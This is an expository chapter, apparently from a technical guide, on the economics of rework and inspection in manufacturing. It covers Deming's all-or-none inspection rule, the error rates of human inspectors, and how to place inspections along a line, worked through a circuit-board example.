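The right limit on rework attempts varies by industry. Hajji and colleagues note that manufacturers cannot rework ceramic tiles at all, while technicians rework dental prostheses until they fit because each is expensive and made for one patient. In a second paper, *Modelling KPIs of multi-product manufacturing systems*, Hajji, Dhouib and Gharbi (2026) add bottles, which a plant can empty and refill indefinitely. They also note that most earlier models assumed either one rework that always works or an endless series. Their models allow any limit, but assume that every part that reaches its last permitted attempt is accepted. This assumption weakens the finding in *Performance of Production Cells with Scrap and Reworks* that a single rework attempt gives the best yield. In the model, yield improves under a lower limit partly because there are fewer inspections at which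 a part can be scrapped.

Rework can also damage the product. Reheating a joint may lift a copper pad or weaken the joint beside it, and the board may still pass inspection. Patrick Valentine, a Six Sigma manager at Uyemura USA, warns in a circuit-board trade magazine that rework often stresses a product in non-standard ways and can make it fail early. Suppose that an extra 5% of reworked boards fail in customers' hands, at a cost of $200 each. That takes $10 off the value of a successful rework and raises the break-even chance from 16.7% to 23%, so the second attempt, with its 20% chance of success, is no longer worth making.

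The value of a board also depends on whether the factory is short of capacity. Bohn and Terwiesch (1999), in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, show that minimising cost can lead to the wrong decision about when to rework, and find that yield matters most when capacity is tight. In their examples from hard disk manufacturing, a rise of three percentage points in yield can be worth about 6% of gross revenue and 17% of contribution (revenue minus variable costs).

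For example, suppose the oven is the bottleneck on the circuit-board line, the factory can sell every board it makes, and reworking a bad joint takes another pass through the oven. A pass produces a good board 90% of the time when the board is new, but only 80% of the time when it is being reworked. Scrapping the failures would therefore increase output, and rework pays only if the paste and components it saves are worth more than the lost sales. But a board that fails at stage 4 has already used its oven time, so even an expensive repair on a bench may be better than scrapping it.

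### Measuring whether rework helps

The calculations above require an estimate of how much the rework helps, and factory records can easily give a misleading one. If reworked boards fail more often than others, the rework may have damaged them, or they may have been worse to begin with.

Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues (2024), in *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning*, tackled this problem at ams Osram, a maker of optical semiconductors. The factory turns blue light-emitting diodes (LEDs) white by spraying them with layers of phosphor. It processes each panel of 784 chips as one lot, so every chip gets the same treatment. After spraying, a machine measures 36 of the chips, and an operator uses their average colour and the number of invalid measurements to decide whether to spray another layer. An extra layer can correct chips that are still too blue, but excess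 phosphor cannot be removed. Nobody knows whether the decision was right until the final inspection, two production stages later.

The researchers had records of 69,046 lots. They set aside those where the right decision was obvious, which left 47,582. Among these, reworked lots had a yield 5.8 percentage points lower than the others. Operators tend to rework the lots that look worst, so this difference reflects both the condition of the lots beforehand and the effect of the extra layer. The lower yield alone is therefore not a reason to stop reworking.

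To separate the two, the researchers used *double machine learning*. One model predicts a lot's final yield from its measurements, the factory's workload and the rework decision. A second model predicts how likely an operator was to rework the lot. For each lot, the method calculates the difference between the predicted yields with and without rework, then corrects it using the actual yield. The correction gives more weight to lots that received an unlikely decision, since these are the best evidence of what would have happened to similar lots under the other decision.

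| Estimate | Change in yield (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of reworked lots with the rest | −5.8 | −7.8 to −3.9 |
| Effect of reworking every lot | +0.9 | +0.4 to +1.5 |
| Effect on the lots that operators did rework | +4.2 | +3.0 to +5.3 |

The operators were therefore choosing fairly well, and their rework was helping lots that would otherwise have done even worse. The researchers used 70% of the data to design new rules for when to rework and the other 30% to estimate their effect. Compared with never reworking, the operators' decisions added less than one percentage point to the yield of the whole group, while the best rules added two to three. A rule based only on the chips' average position along the main colour scale did about as well as more complicated ones, which makes it practical for a factory to adopt.

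Rework seemed to do slight harm when the factory was quiet, perhaps because operators experimented more. Under heavy workloads, operators appeared to skip rework that would have been worthwhile.

The reversal from −5.8 to +4.2 is the most useful result for other factories, because the same bias will arise wherever people choose which units to rework. The gain of two to three points is less certain. It comes from historical records, not from a trial in which operators followed the new rules, and applies only to the lots where the decision was not obvious. The estimate also relies on the records including everything that influenced both the operator's decision and the yield. Schwarz and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded influence would have to be stronger than most of those they had measured to cancel the gain.

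### When rework wears out the machine

The calculations so far assume that each stage has a fixed failure rate. In *Joint optimization for production operations considering reworking*, Shen, Li and Zhang (2024) instead model a failure rate that rises as the machine wears. Every job in their model wears the machine, and a defective job adds further wear in proportion to how far it is out of specification. A worn machine works more slowly and makes more defects, which lead to more rework and more wear.

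Even weak feedback of this kind can overload a busy stage. Suppose the failure rate at stage 3 is 10%, plus two percentage points for every 10% of extra passes. The failure rate then settles at 13%, and the average number of passes per board rises from 1.11 to 1.15. If the stage was 88% busy before any rework, its load rises to 101%, and the queue grows without limit.

Shen and colleagues therefore choose the order of jobs, the timing of maintenance and the handling of rework together. Their method leaves gaps in the schedule for expected rework. It makes a new schedule only when the share of defective jobs since the last one passes a threshold, because constant rescheduling takes a lot of computing time. In simulations with four machines and 100 to 300 jobs, its schedules finished sooner and had lower maintenance costs than those from four general-purpose search methods. It also outperformed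 a version of itself that planned production and maintenance separately. That comparison is better evidence for combining the decisions, because the general-purpose methods also used a different maintenance policy. Nobody tried the method in a real factory, where engineers would first have to measure how much wear each defective job causes.

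## Deciding whether one inspection pays

Suppose the factory is considering an inspection after stage 2 of the circuit-board line, where 50 boards in every 1,000 have a misplaced component. Examining a board costs $1. Fixing a bad board found there costs $10, which covers the $3 repair and the work of taking the board off the line and putting it back. A bad board that gets through goes into the oven and fails the final test, and finding and fixing the fault then costs $50. Catching the defect early therefore saves $40 per bad board.

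If the inspector never makes a mistake, examining 1,000 boards costs $1,000 and avoids losses of $2,000. With 25 bad boards instead of 50, the inspection would only just cover its cost. More generally, let p be the defect rate, c the cost of examining one unit and S the loss avoided for each defect caught. Examining a unit costs c and saves pS on average, so it pays if

p > c/S.

The right-hand side is the break-even defect rate, here 1/40, or 2.5%. The same comparison applies to every unit, so the cheapest policy is to inspect all of them if the defect rate is above break-even and none if it is below.

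### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming, who objected to relying on inspection, derives the same rule for purchased parts in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad* (the Spanish edition of his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*). In his notation, k1 is the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 is the cost of dismantling, repairing, reassembling and retesting a product that fails because of a bad part. Replacing a bad part with a good one costs an average of k, whether the company finds it early or late. If a fraction p of the parts are bad, inspecting every part costs k1 + pk per part, and inspecting none costs p(k2 + k). The difference is k1 − pk2, so the break-even rate is k1/k2 and doesn't depend on k. In the circuit-board example, k1 is $1 and k2 is $40.

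The rule has four conditions, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) also lists:

1. The decision concerns a single part.
2. The company tests the finished product before it leaves the plant.
3. A bad part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does.
4. The company has a supply of parts to replace the bad ones.

The defect rate can vary from lot to lot, as long as every lot is below break-even or every lot is above it. If the supplier's process is in *statistical control*, meaning that defects vary only at random around a steady average, only the average matters, and individual lots can fall on either side of break-even.

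Deming applies the rule to several companies.

| What the company checks | Cost of a check | Loss avoided per defect | Break-even rate | Defect rate | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits for televisions | $0.30 | $30 | 1% | 0.015% | Check none |
| Car engines before further assembly | $20 | $960 | 2.1% | 2% | Almost no difference |
| Bank transactions | $0.25 | $500 | 0.05% | At least 0.1% | Check all |
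| Metal rods before coating | $0.07 | $15 | 0.47% | 1% | Check all |

The television maker wasted almost 30 cents per circuit by testing every one. That came to nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits, close to 10% of the cost of making the set. The engineer in charge had told Deming that he did not need statistical quality control because he inspected everything. Testing an engine costs $20 and saves $19.20, so the choice hardly matters. Deming would keep testing in such a case, because full inspection is the fastest way to gather information.

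The coated rods need a slightly different formula, because the company cannot repair a finished rod and has to downgrade or scrap it. With no replacement cost to cancel, the break-even rate becomes k1/(k2 × q), where q is the share of good parts. With q at 99%, the break-even rate is almost unchanged.

SPC for Excel teaches the rule with a pack of cards. Each player deals 15 cards as parts, and clubs count as defective, so p is 25%. If an inspection costs $1 and a repair downstream costs $10, the break-even rate is 10%. Inspecting everything then costs about $20 on average, and inspecting nothing costs about $42. If an inspection costs $2 and a repair costs $5, the break-even rate is 40%. Inspecting everything then costs about $40 on average, and inspecting nothing costs about $29.

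### Why sampling loses

Examining some of the parts looks like a sensible compromise, but under these conditions it always costs more than the better of the two extremes. Suppose the inspector examines a random fraction f of the parts. Leaving out the small cost of replacements, the average cost per part is

f × k1 + (1 − f) × pk2.

This is a straight line in f, so its lowest point is at one end. Deming describes a hard-disk maker that received aluminium discs in lots of 1,000, inspected 65 from each lot, and hardly ever rejected a lot. About 2.5% of the discs had visible faults. Inspecting a disc cost 7 cents, and a fault that got through wasted $11 of work. The sampling plan cost 39 cents per disc, compared with about 40 cents for no inspection and 20 cents for full inspection. Inspecting 6.5% of the discs gave the company about 6.5% of the available saving.

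In *acceptance sampling*, the inspector uses a sample mainly to decide whether to accept the rest of the lot or screen it, not to catch many defects directly. Deming argues that the sample can't guide this decision when the process is in statistical control. By a theorem that Alexander Mood published in 1943, the number of defects in the sample is then independent of the number in the rest of the lot. The rest of a lot that fails is therefore no worse, on average, than the rest of one that passes, and Deming remarks that tossing a coin would choose lots for screening just as well and cost less.

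If lots are more uniform than chance would make them, the usual decision rule is backwards. Suppose each lot contains one part from each of 20 machines, and one machine makes only defective parts while the others make only good ones. Every lot then has exactly one defective part. If the sample includes that part, the rest of the lot has no defects. Otherwise, the defective part is still in the rest of the lot.

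Deming sometimes overstates how much sampling costs. In one of his examples, a subassembly costs $24 to test and $780 to replace later if it is defective, and 2% are defective. The break-even defect rate is 3.1%, so the cheapest policy is not to test. He writes that a standard military sampling plan would double the minimum cost. But by his own formula, skipping the test costs $15.60 per unit on average and testing every unit costs $24, so no sampling plan could raise the minimum cost by much more than half.

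Mood's theorem applies when the defect rate is steady. A sample then gives no information about the rest of the lot beyond what the company would know from the average rate. But it does give information about the average rate and whether that rate has changed. Deming therefore advises companies that choose not to inspect lots to keep examining small routine samples and plotting the results, and SPC for Excel gives the same advice. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a master's thesis written for a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, complains that critics of acceptance sampling recommend control charts without acknowledging that the charts rely on samples too. That is true, but a control chart uses the sample to judge the process, while acceptance sampling uses it to judge the rest of the lot.

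When defects are very rare, samples do little for either purpose. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a supplier that delivers 1,000 parts a day and has had three bad parts in the last million. Without any inspection, the next lot has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Finding no defects in a sample of 260 parts raises that to 99.7%, and finding none in a sample of 760 raises it to 99.9%. But one bad part would be good evidence that something had changed at the supplier, and Baudin would then inspect every part until the supplier had solved the problem.

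### When the defect rate is unstable

To use the rule, a company needs a value for p, which it can only get by inspecting. Puntel adds that the rate may drift, so the company has to estimate it again from time to time. Drift matters only when it could take the rate past the break-even point. The television maker's defect rate could have risen sixtyfold without making full inspection worthwhile.

When a supplier's quality swings unpredictably across the break-even rate, Deming recommends either inspecting everything or following rules from Joyce Orsini's 1982 doctoral dissertation. Under these rules, the company inspects every part if k2 is at least 1,000 times k1, and none if k2 is less than ten times k1. In between, it tests 200 parts from each lot, accepts the rest if all 200 are good, and inspects the rest if any are bad. Sampling makes sense here because lots differ in quality, so a bad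 sample is evidence of a bad lot.

Orsini's rules are easy to apply but crude. On the circuit-board line, k2 is 40 times k1, so the rules require a sample of 200. A large lot with a defect rate of 0.5% would fail 63% of the time, even though that rate is far below the break-even rate of 2.5%. Deming treats the rules as a stopgap to use while the company and its supplier bring the process under control.

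Papadakis tested Deming's rule against several manufacturing cases in *The Deming Inspection Criterion for Choosing Zero or 100 Percent Inspection* (1985). The factories' practice agreed with the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule recommended it. Deming hoped that better processes would eventually make such inspection unnecessary, but in several of the cases this had not happened over a long period, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely. He also notes that the rule assumes continuous monitoring with control charts, so that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector.

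### When the costs are unknown

The cost of a missed defect, k2, is often harder to estimate than the defect rate. Puntel notes that the figures come from several departments, and that the same analyst can reach completely different answers by including slightly different costs. An analyst in doubt may be tempted to overestimate k2, which makes full inspection look worthwhile almost everywhere.

The cost of a defect is hardest to estimate when the defect reaches a customer. Baudin calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but thinks that most of the cost of accepting a defect is damage to the company's reputation, which nobody can easily put a number on. Deming (1975) likewise writes in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the business lost as a result. The second condition of his rule avoids the problem,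 because the company finds the bad products in its own final test.

Inspection pays if the loss avoided per defect is greater than c/p, so an engineer can often decide without knowing that loss exactly. For the television maker, the threshold is $0.30/0.00015, or $2,000. Its estimate of the loss was $30, so even a large error would not have changed the decision. For the boards after stage 2, the threshold is $20, and the estimate of $40 leaves much less room for error.

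Some defects do not show up in any affordable test. Deming mentions chrome plating, whose faults may appear only after months of use. Some tests also destroy the product, such as burning a lamp until it fails. Inspecting every unit would then leave nothing to sell, so the all-or-none rule cannot apply. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of the American military's bullets in the Second World War, which could not all be tested, though testing none risked failures in battle. Deming replies that the manufacturer should bring the process under control so that the product is right the first time. That would improve future bullets, but it does not help an officer decide whether to accept crates that have already arrived.

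### A checker that makes mistakes

Now suppose the inspector after stage 2 has a miss rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 2%. Among 1,000 boards with 50 defective, the inspector catches 40 bad boards, lets 10 escape and rejects 19 of the 950 good ones. About a third of the 59 rejected boards are good. A wrongly rejected board also costs $10, because a technician has to take it off the line and search for a fault.

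The 40 catches avoid $1,600 in losses. After subtracting $1,000 for the inspections and $190 for the false rejects, the factory saves $410. A perfect inspector would have saved it $1,000.

To find the new break-even rate, let m be the miss rate, r the false-reject rate, L the loss from an escape, h the cost of handling a caught defect and g the cost of a wrongly rejected unit. Without inspection, the average cost per unit is pL. With inspection, it is

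c + p[(1 − m)h + mL] + (1 − p)rg.

The terms are the inspection itself, the defects caught or missed, and the good units rejected. Setting the two costs equal and solving for p gives the break-even rate:

p* = (c + rg) / [(1 − m)(L − h) + rg].

With c = 1, L = 50, h = 10 and g = 10, this is 1.2/32.2, or 3.7%. If m and r are zero, it reduces to c/(L − h), which is the 2.5% for a perfect inspector. The next table compares five inspectors, the last with error rates measured in an experiment on real inspectors.

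| Miss rate | False-reject rate | Break-even defect rate | Saving per 1,000 boards at a 5% defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.5% | $1,000 |
| 0% | 2% | 3.0% | $810 |
| 20% | 0% | 3.1% | $600 |
| 20% | 2% | 3.7% | $410 |
| 15% | 35% | 12.0% | −$2,625 |

Even a small false-reject rate can be expensive because it applies to all the good units, and most units are good. Misses matter most when the inspection was barely worthwhile to begin with. In the bank example, Deming assumed an error rate of 0.1%, twice the break-even rate of 0.05%. But he says that a person checking transactions may find only half the errors, or two in three at best. Finding half doubles the break-even rate to 0.1%, so checking every transaction is then worthwhile only if errors are more common than he assumed.

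Even if the inspector makes mistakes, the best policy is still to inspect every unit or none, as long as the mistakes are independent from one unit to the next. Each inspection then has the same average cost and benefit, so inspecting half the units gives half the saving or loss of inspecting them all.

To decide whether a cheap, less accurate test is good enough, Deming has the company put 200 parts through both that test and the best available one, then count the disagreements. Each bad part that the cheap test passes costs k2, and each good part it rejects costs the price of a part. The company subtracts these losses from the money saved on testing. For example, if a cheaper camera saves $160 over 200 boards but passes four bad ones that cost $40 each, the losses cancel the saving. This result is very uncertain, because the standard error of a small count is about its square root, which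 is two for a count of four. Deming advises testing another 200 or 400 parts if the answer is unclear, and keeping the better test if doubt remains.

A cheap test can also save money as a first screen. If the company can adjust it so that it never passes a bad part, only the parts it rejects need the better test. In Deming's example, the better test costs $1.20, and the cheap one costs 10 cents and rejects 40% of the parts. The average cost per part falls from $1.20 to 58 cents. The screen can wrongly reject many good parts because the better test corrects those errors.

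### How accurate human inspectors are

Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015) reports one of the larger experiments on human inspectors. At US nuclear weapons sites, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. Their detection rate was only a little above the industry average of 80%, and they achieved it by rejecting far more good parts than usual.

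*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides from the middle of the project, describes the design. The parts were foil tabs from components critical to both detonation and safety. Participants needed at least a year of inspection experience and had to train until they reached 90% accuracy. They then examined 100 tabs, at about a minute each, and rated their confidence in every decision. After that, they examined 40 tabs that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. The early results suggested that this second look might improve accuracy, but the final analysis found it neither effective nor efficient. A weakness of the method is that the second inspector never sees a defect that the first confidently missed.

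On the circuit-board line, inspectors with these error rates would reject about 375 boards in 1,000, and 89% of the rejected boards would be good. Inspection would save money only if more than 12% of the boards were defective. The same inspectors could still be worth employing where a missed defect does more harm. At a defect rate of 5%, they would save money if each defect they caught avoided a loss of more than about $102, and a faulty detonator part presumably causes a much larger loss.

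The weapons inspectors were not unusually careless. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (2017), by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that error rates of 20% to 30% are typical, and that inspectors achieve rates of about one error in 1,000 only on very simple tasks. Recent studies of penetrant testing, which uses a liquid to make surface cracks visible, found detection rates of around 50%. In most studies, misses are much more common than false rejects. The opposite was true of the weapons inspectors, perhaps because people who inspect dangerous parts prefer to reject anything doubtful. Inspectors also miss defects when they have too little time and reject good parts when they have too much.

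It is hard to improve inspection by selecting better inspectors. Over seven studies, one of the review's contributors collected data from more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners. Their accuracy varied greatly, but no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation. According to See's slides, inspectors' performance also changes over time, and no defect is found by every inspector. A factory that uses the break-even formula should therefore measure its own inspectors from time to time, for example by mixing boards with known faults into the normal flow.

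### Rare defects and second inspectors

See and colleagues list the defect rate among the factors that affect performance, but do not say how much it matters. They say that human detection becomes ineffective when only one unit in a million is defective, and that factories then watch for shifts in the process instead of looking for defects. Deming likewise warns that inspection, whether by people or machines, does not find all the defects, especially rare ones.

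As defects become rarer, a larger share of an inspector's rejections are false, even if the inspector's accuracy stays the same. With a miss rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 2%, a line with one bad board in 1,000 would produce about 20 false rejects for every 0.8 defects caught. About 96% of the rejected boards would be good, and technicians might reasonably stop taking rejections seriously. If the miss rate also rose to 50%, the break-even defect rate on the circuit-board line would rise from 3.7% to 5.9%. So a factory that reduces its defect rate may reach the point where inspection stops paying sooner than it would if the miss rate stayed fixed.

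A second inspector can catch defects that the first one misses. If each inspector independently misses 20% of defects, and the factory rejects any board that either one rejects, only 4% of defects escape, though false rejects rise from 2% to about 4%. But an inspector who knows that a colleague will also look may take less care. See and colleagues include multiple inspections in their list of factors, again without a figure for the effect. If the two inspectors still made their mistakes independently, each one's miss rate would have to rise to about 45% before the pair let through as many defects as one careful inspector who misses 20%.

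The assumption that inspectors miss defects independently is the weaker one. In See's early results, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. Suppose each inspector has a 90% chance of finding an easy defect and a 10% chance of finding a hard one, and the two types are equally common. One inspector finds 50% of all defects. Two would find 75% if every defect were equally hard to find, but here they find only 59%, because the second misses most of the defects that the first missed.

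Inspectors who confer lose still more. Deming describes two inspectors of hides who for years had recorded a single agreed opinion of each bale. He warns that such a consensus may be only the opinion of the more senior or forceful person. The two then began working separately, with both examining every twentieth bale and comparing their results on a chart. After almost a year they rarely disagreed, but Deming points out that this shows only that they were using the same system, not that they were right. For critical office work, he recommends that two people do the same calculation separately and a machine compare the answers, so that an error escapes only if both make the same mistake.

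### Does a defect cost ten times more at each stage?

Quality engineers often say that the cost of a defect rises tenfold at each stage it passes. If this were true, early inspection would usually be the better choice. A $3 repair at stage 2 would cost $30 at stage 3 and $300 at stage 4. At $300 per missed defect, inspecting each board for $1 after stage 2 would pay even at a defect rate of less than half a percent.

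It is unclear who first put the figure at ten. Deming writes in passing, without giving data, that k2 generally rises rapidly, "perhaps" ten times, with each stage of work. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he says that an error in office work may cost 20, 50 or 100 times as much to correct after several stages as at the start, whereas three tenfold increases would multiply the cost by 1,000.

In his car-engine example, repairing an engine that fails its first test costs $40, and repairing one that fails after assembly into the drivetrain costs $1,000, or 25 times as much. The other ratios in his examples, such as the bank's $500 correction to its 25-cent inspection, compare a repair with an inspection, so they are not evidence of how costs grow from stage to stage. The engine figures do not match the rule, and a single pair of figures from one manufacturer could not establish a general rule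 even if they did.

Arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt a constant factor. For the loss from scrapping a unit to rise tenfold at every stage, each stage would have to add nine times the value of all the earlier ones combined. On a line whose four stages cost about the same, the loss at stage 4 is four times the loss at stage 1. The factor also depends on what counts as a stage. If the factory divided stage 3 into two on paper, the tenfold rule would make a defect from stage 2 ten times more expensive by the end of the line, although the boards had not changed.

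The claim that late discovery costs more is much better supported than the multiple of ten. Baudin explains why. A bad part found at assembly disrupts the work there. One found at the final test sends the whole product to a repair area, where someone may have to take it apart, and one that reaches the market may injure a customer. These costs jump when a part becomes hard to reach or a product leaves the plant, and may hardly rise in between. On the circuit-board line, the oven probably causes one such jump, because a technician can lift a misplaced chip off wet paste but has to unsolder it after the oven. An engineer can find the jumps by recording where each defect began, where someone found it and what the repair cost. A few dozen such records would be a better basis for k2 than a multiple of ten.

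## Choosing where on the line to inspect

A single inspection is worth doing if the defect rate is above the inspection's break-even rate. That test is not enough when a line has several inspections, because each defect one inspector catches leaves one fewer for the next to find. The engineer has to compare whole inspection plans, and a line with n stages has 2^n of them.

Suppose the four stages of the circuit-board line cost $10, $10, $40 and $20 per board, and an inspection costs $2 anywhere on the line. The inspectors are perfect and can see defects from any earlier stage. The factory scraps every defective board the inspectors find and loses $300 on each one that reaches a customer. The table gives the average cost per board started, including those losses, for all 16 inspection plans.

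| Inspections before the end of the line | No final inspection | Final inspection after stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $136.17 | $82.00 |
| After stage 1 | $130.77 | $82.56 |
| After stage 2 | $113.33 | $79.72 |
| After stage 3 | $86.30 | $80.43 |
| After stages 1 and 2 | $115.09 | $81.48 |
| After stages 1 and 3 | $87.26 | $81.39 |
| After stages 2 and 3 | $85.40 | $79.54 |
| After stages 1, 2 and 3 | $87.16 | $81.30 |

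Without inspection, every board takes $80 of work, and the 18.7% that ship with a defect add an average of $56.17 per board. A final inspection removes that loss for $2. Inspecting after every stage saves another 70 cents, because the factory stops working on boards that are already defective. The cheapest plan, at $79.54, inspects after stages 2, 3 and 4.

### How inspections affect one another

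The inspection after stage 2 comes just before the most expensive operation. It finds the 6.9% of boards that went wrong at stage 1 or 2. Without it, the factory would spend another $42 on soldering and inspecting each of these boards before scrapping it. Avoiding that saves $2.90 per board started, or 90 cents after paying for the inspection.

An inspection after stage 1 would also cost $2, but only 2% of boards are bad at that point. The inspector after stage 2 would catch them anyway, so finding them earlier saves only $12 each. That is 24 cents per board started, for a net loss of $1.76. The next table applies the break-even rule to each inspection, assuming the other inspections in the cheapest plan are in place.

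| Inspection after | Loss avoided per bad board | Break-even defect rate | Share of boards that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | $12 | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Stage 2 | $42 | 4.8% | 6.9% |
| Stage 3 | $22 | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Stage 4 | $300 | 0.7% | 3.0% |

These figures depend on the other inspections in the plan. The inspection after stage 1 would save $5.40 per board if it were the only one on the line, because the bad boards it caught would otherwise go through three more stages and on to customers. Adding it to the cheapest plan would reduce what the stage 2 inspection saves from 90 cents to 10 cents.

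The inspection after stage 3 saves only 19 cents. An engineer who had seen 100 failures in 1,000 boards could not be sure that it saved anything, because the true failure rate could easily be as low as 8%. The decision matters little, though, because either choice costs almost the same.

The price of an inspection matters more. At less than about 20 cents, inspecting after every stage would be worthwhile. Above $2.22, the inspection after stage 3 is no longer worth paying for, and above $4.45, only the final inspection is. The final inspection would be worth up to $56.

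### Finding the cheapest plan without trying them all

Comparing 16 plans by hand is easy, but a line with 100 stages has about 10^30 plans. Dynamic programming avoids most of those comparisons by working backward from the end of the line. This works because every board that passes a perfect inspection is clean, so the best plan for the rest of the line doesn't depend on what happened to the board earlier.

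After a board passes an inspection at the end of stage 3, the factory can finish and inspect it for $22, or finish it for $20 and ship it unchecked. Shipping it unchecked adds a 3% chance of losing $300, which brings the expected cost to $29. Inspecting is cheaper, so the remaining cost for a clean board at this point is $22.

Suppose a board has just passed an inspection after stage 2. Inspecting next after stage 3 costs $42, and the 90% of boards that continue cost another $22 each, for an average total of $61.80 per board. Waiting until after stage 4 to inspect costs $62. The engineer works back to the start of the line in the same way, reusing the lowest cost found for each later point.

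| Board is clean after | Next inspection after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 | | | | **$22.00** | $29.00 |
| Stage 2 | | | **$61.80** | $62.00 | $98.10 |
| Stage 1 | | **$70.71** | $70.81 | $72.00 | $121.20 |
| Start of line | $81.30 | **$79.54** | $80.43 | $82.00 | $136.17 |

Reading the rows from the bottom up then gives the cheapest plan. From the start of the line, the best next inspection is after stage 2, then after stage 3, then after stage 4. This took 14 calculations, only slightly fewer than the number of plans, but a line with 100 stages would take only about 5,150.

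### From fractions to shortest routes

Lindsay and Bishop treated the amount of inspection at each point as a variable, which makes the number of possible plans infinite. They showed that the total cost of inspection and scrap is still lowest at an *extreme point*, a corner of the set of possible plans. On the circuit-board line, the corners are the 16 plans in the first table.

In *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, White (1966) reached a similar result for batches in which the factory replaces defective items with good ones. Under certain conditions, the cheapest plan inspects either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. This extends the all-or-none rule for a single inspection to a whole line.

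A limit on the share of defective products shipped can make partial inspection worthwhile. Suppose a customer accepts up to 1% defective boards, and defects within that limit cost the factory nothing. If boards are clean when they enter stage 4 and the stage spoils 3% of them, the factory can meet the limit by inspecting about 67% at the end. Inspecting the rest would add expense without saving any money.

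The choice between human inspectors and cameras can matter far more than the freedom to inspect only a sample of products. Ronchi, Cafarella and colleagues (2025), in *An MILP Model for Optimizing Quality Inspection Allocation*, planned inspections for an automotive assembly line using mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimizing yes-or-no decisions and quantities together. For each station, the model could choose what share of products to inspect and whether to use people, people with digital aids, or cameras with image-recognition software. The resulting plan placed inspections at a third of the stations and usually covered every product there. Removing the option to sample raised the total cost of quality by at most 0.5% as demand and defect rates varied, while removing the cameras raised it by 43% in the main case.

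White's *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969) treats placing inspections as finding the shortest route on a map. Each possible inspection point is a town. A road between two towns is a stretch of line with no inspections along it, and the road's length is the cost of that stretch. Any route from the start to the end is an inspection plan, so the shortest route is the cheapest plan.

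White also solved the problem for a limited amount of inspection effort. On the circuit-board line, the cheapest plan costs $136.17 with no inspections, $82.00 with one, $79.72 with two, $79.54 with three and $81.30 with four. A factory that can inspect only once should do so at the end of the line, which captures 96% of the largest possible saving. Adding a second inspection after stage 2 raises this to 99.7%.

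These costs fall quickly, flatten out and then rise. Mhada (2026) finds a similar curve on lines of up to 20 unreliable machines, where the planner chooses the storage space between machines as well as the inspection points. The total cost is *convex* in the number of inspection stations, meaning that each extra station saves less than the one before or, once the cost is rising, adds more. A planner who finds the best arrangement for each number of stations in turn can therefore stop as soon as the cost rises.

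### When inspectors make mistakes

If inspectors miss defects, some of the boards that passed the last inspection are bad, so the best decision at each stage depends on the share of bad boards arriving and not just on where the last inspection took place. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, solved this version with dynamic programming too. They showed that the lowest possible cost is a piecewise linear, concave function of that share, so its graph is made of straight segments, each with a lower slope than the last.

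Eppen and Hurst found that it is usually, but not always, best to inspect if the share of bad boards is above some threshold and otherwise not to. To see how this rule can fail, suppose a camera costs $1 per board and misses half the bad boards, while an electrical test just after it costs $4 and misses none. Neither rejects good boards, scrapping a board costs nothing more, and each bad board that ships costs $100. If p is the share of bad boards, the cheapest choices are as follows.

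| Share of bad boards | Cheapest choice | Cost per board |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Neither check | 100p |
| 2% to 6% | Camera only | 1 + 50p |
| 6% to 50% | Electrical test only | 4 |
| Above 50% | Both checks | 5 − 2p |

The factory should therefore use the camera between 2% and 6%, and again above 50%. Between 6% and 50%, the factory tests every board electrically anyway, so the camera adds little. Above 50%, the camera removes enough bad boards that the savings on electrical tests cover its cost. An engineer who decided whether to use the camera without considering the later test would miss this.

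In *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, Ballou and Pazer (1982) studied how much inspectors' mistakes change the best inspection plan. Under some conditions, known, constant error rates greatly changed both the number and the location of inspections. Variation in an inspector's error rates made little difference, which suggests that an engineer should first get the average rates right.

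Misses and false rejects can have opposite effects on the best inspection plan. The next table gives the cost per good board shipped on the circuit-board line, assuming every inspector has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Inspectors | Final inspection only | After stages 2 and 4 | After stages 2, 3 and 4 | After every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $100.89 | $98.09 | **$97.86** | $100.02 |
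| 2% false rejects, no misses | $102.95 | **$100.65** | $102.00 | $104.62 |
| 2% false rejects, 20% misses | $117.05 | $111.72 | **$106.90** | $109.34 |

If each inspection wrongly discards 2% of good boards, the inspection after stage 3 is no longer worthwhile. If the inspectors also miss 20% of bad boards, it becomes worthwhile again because it gives another chance to catch them. The benefit would be smaller if all the inspectors tended to miss the same defects.

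### Choosing what to minimise

The table of inspectors' mistakes gives cost per good board because cost per board started can fall when inspectors wrongly scrap good boards, since the factory spends nothing more on those boards. With 2% false rejects and no misses, the lowest cost per board started drops from $79.54 to $78.02, although the factory ships fewer good boards. If an inspector rejected every board after stage 1, the cost per board started would drop to $12.

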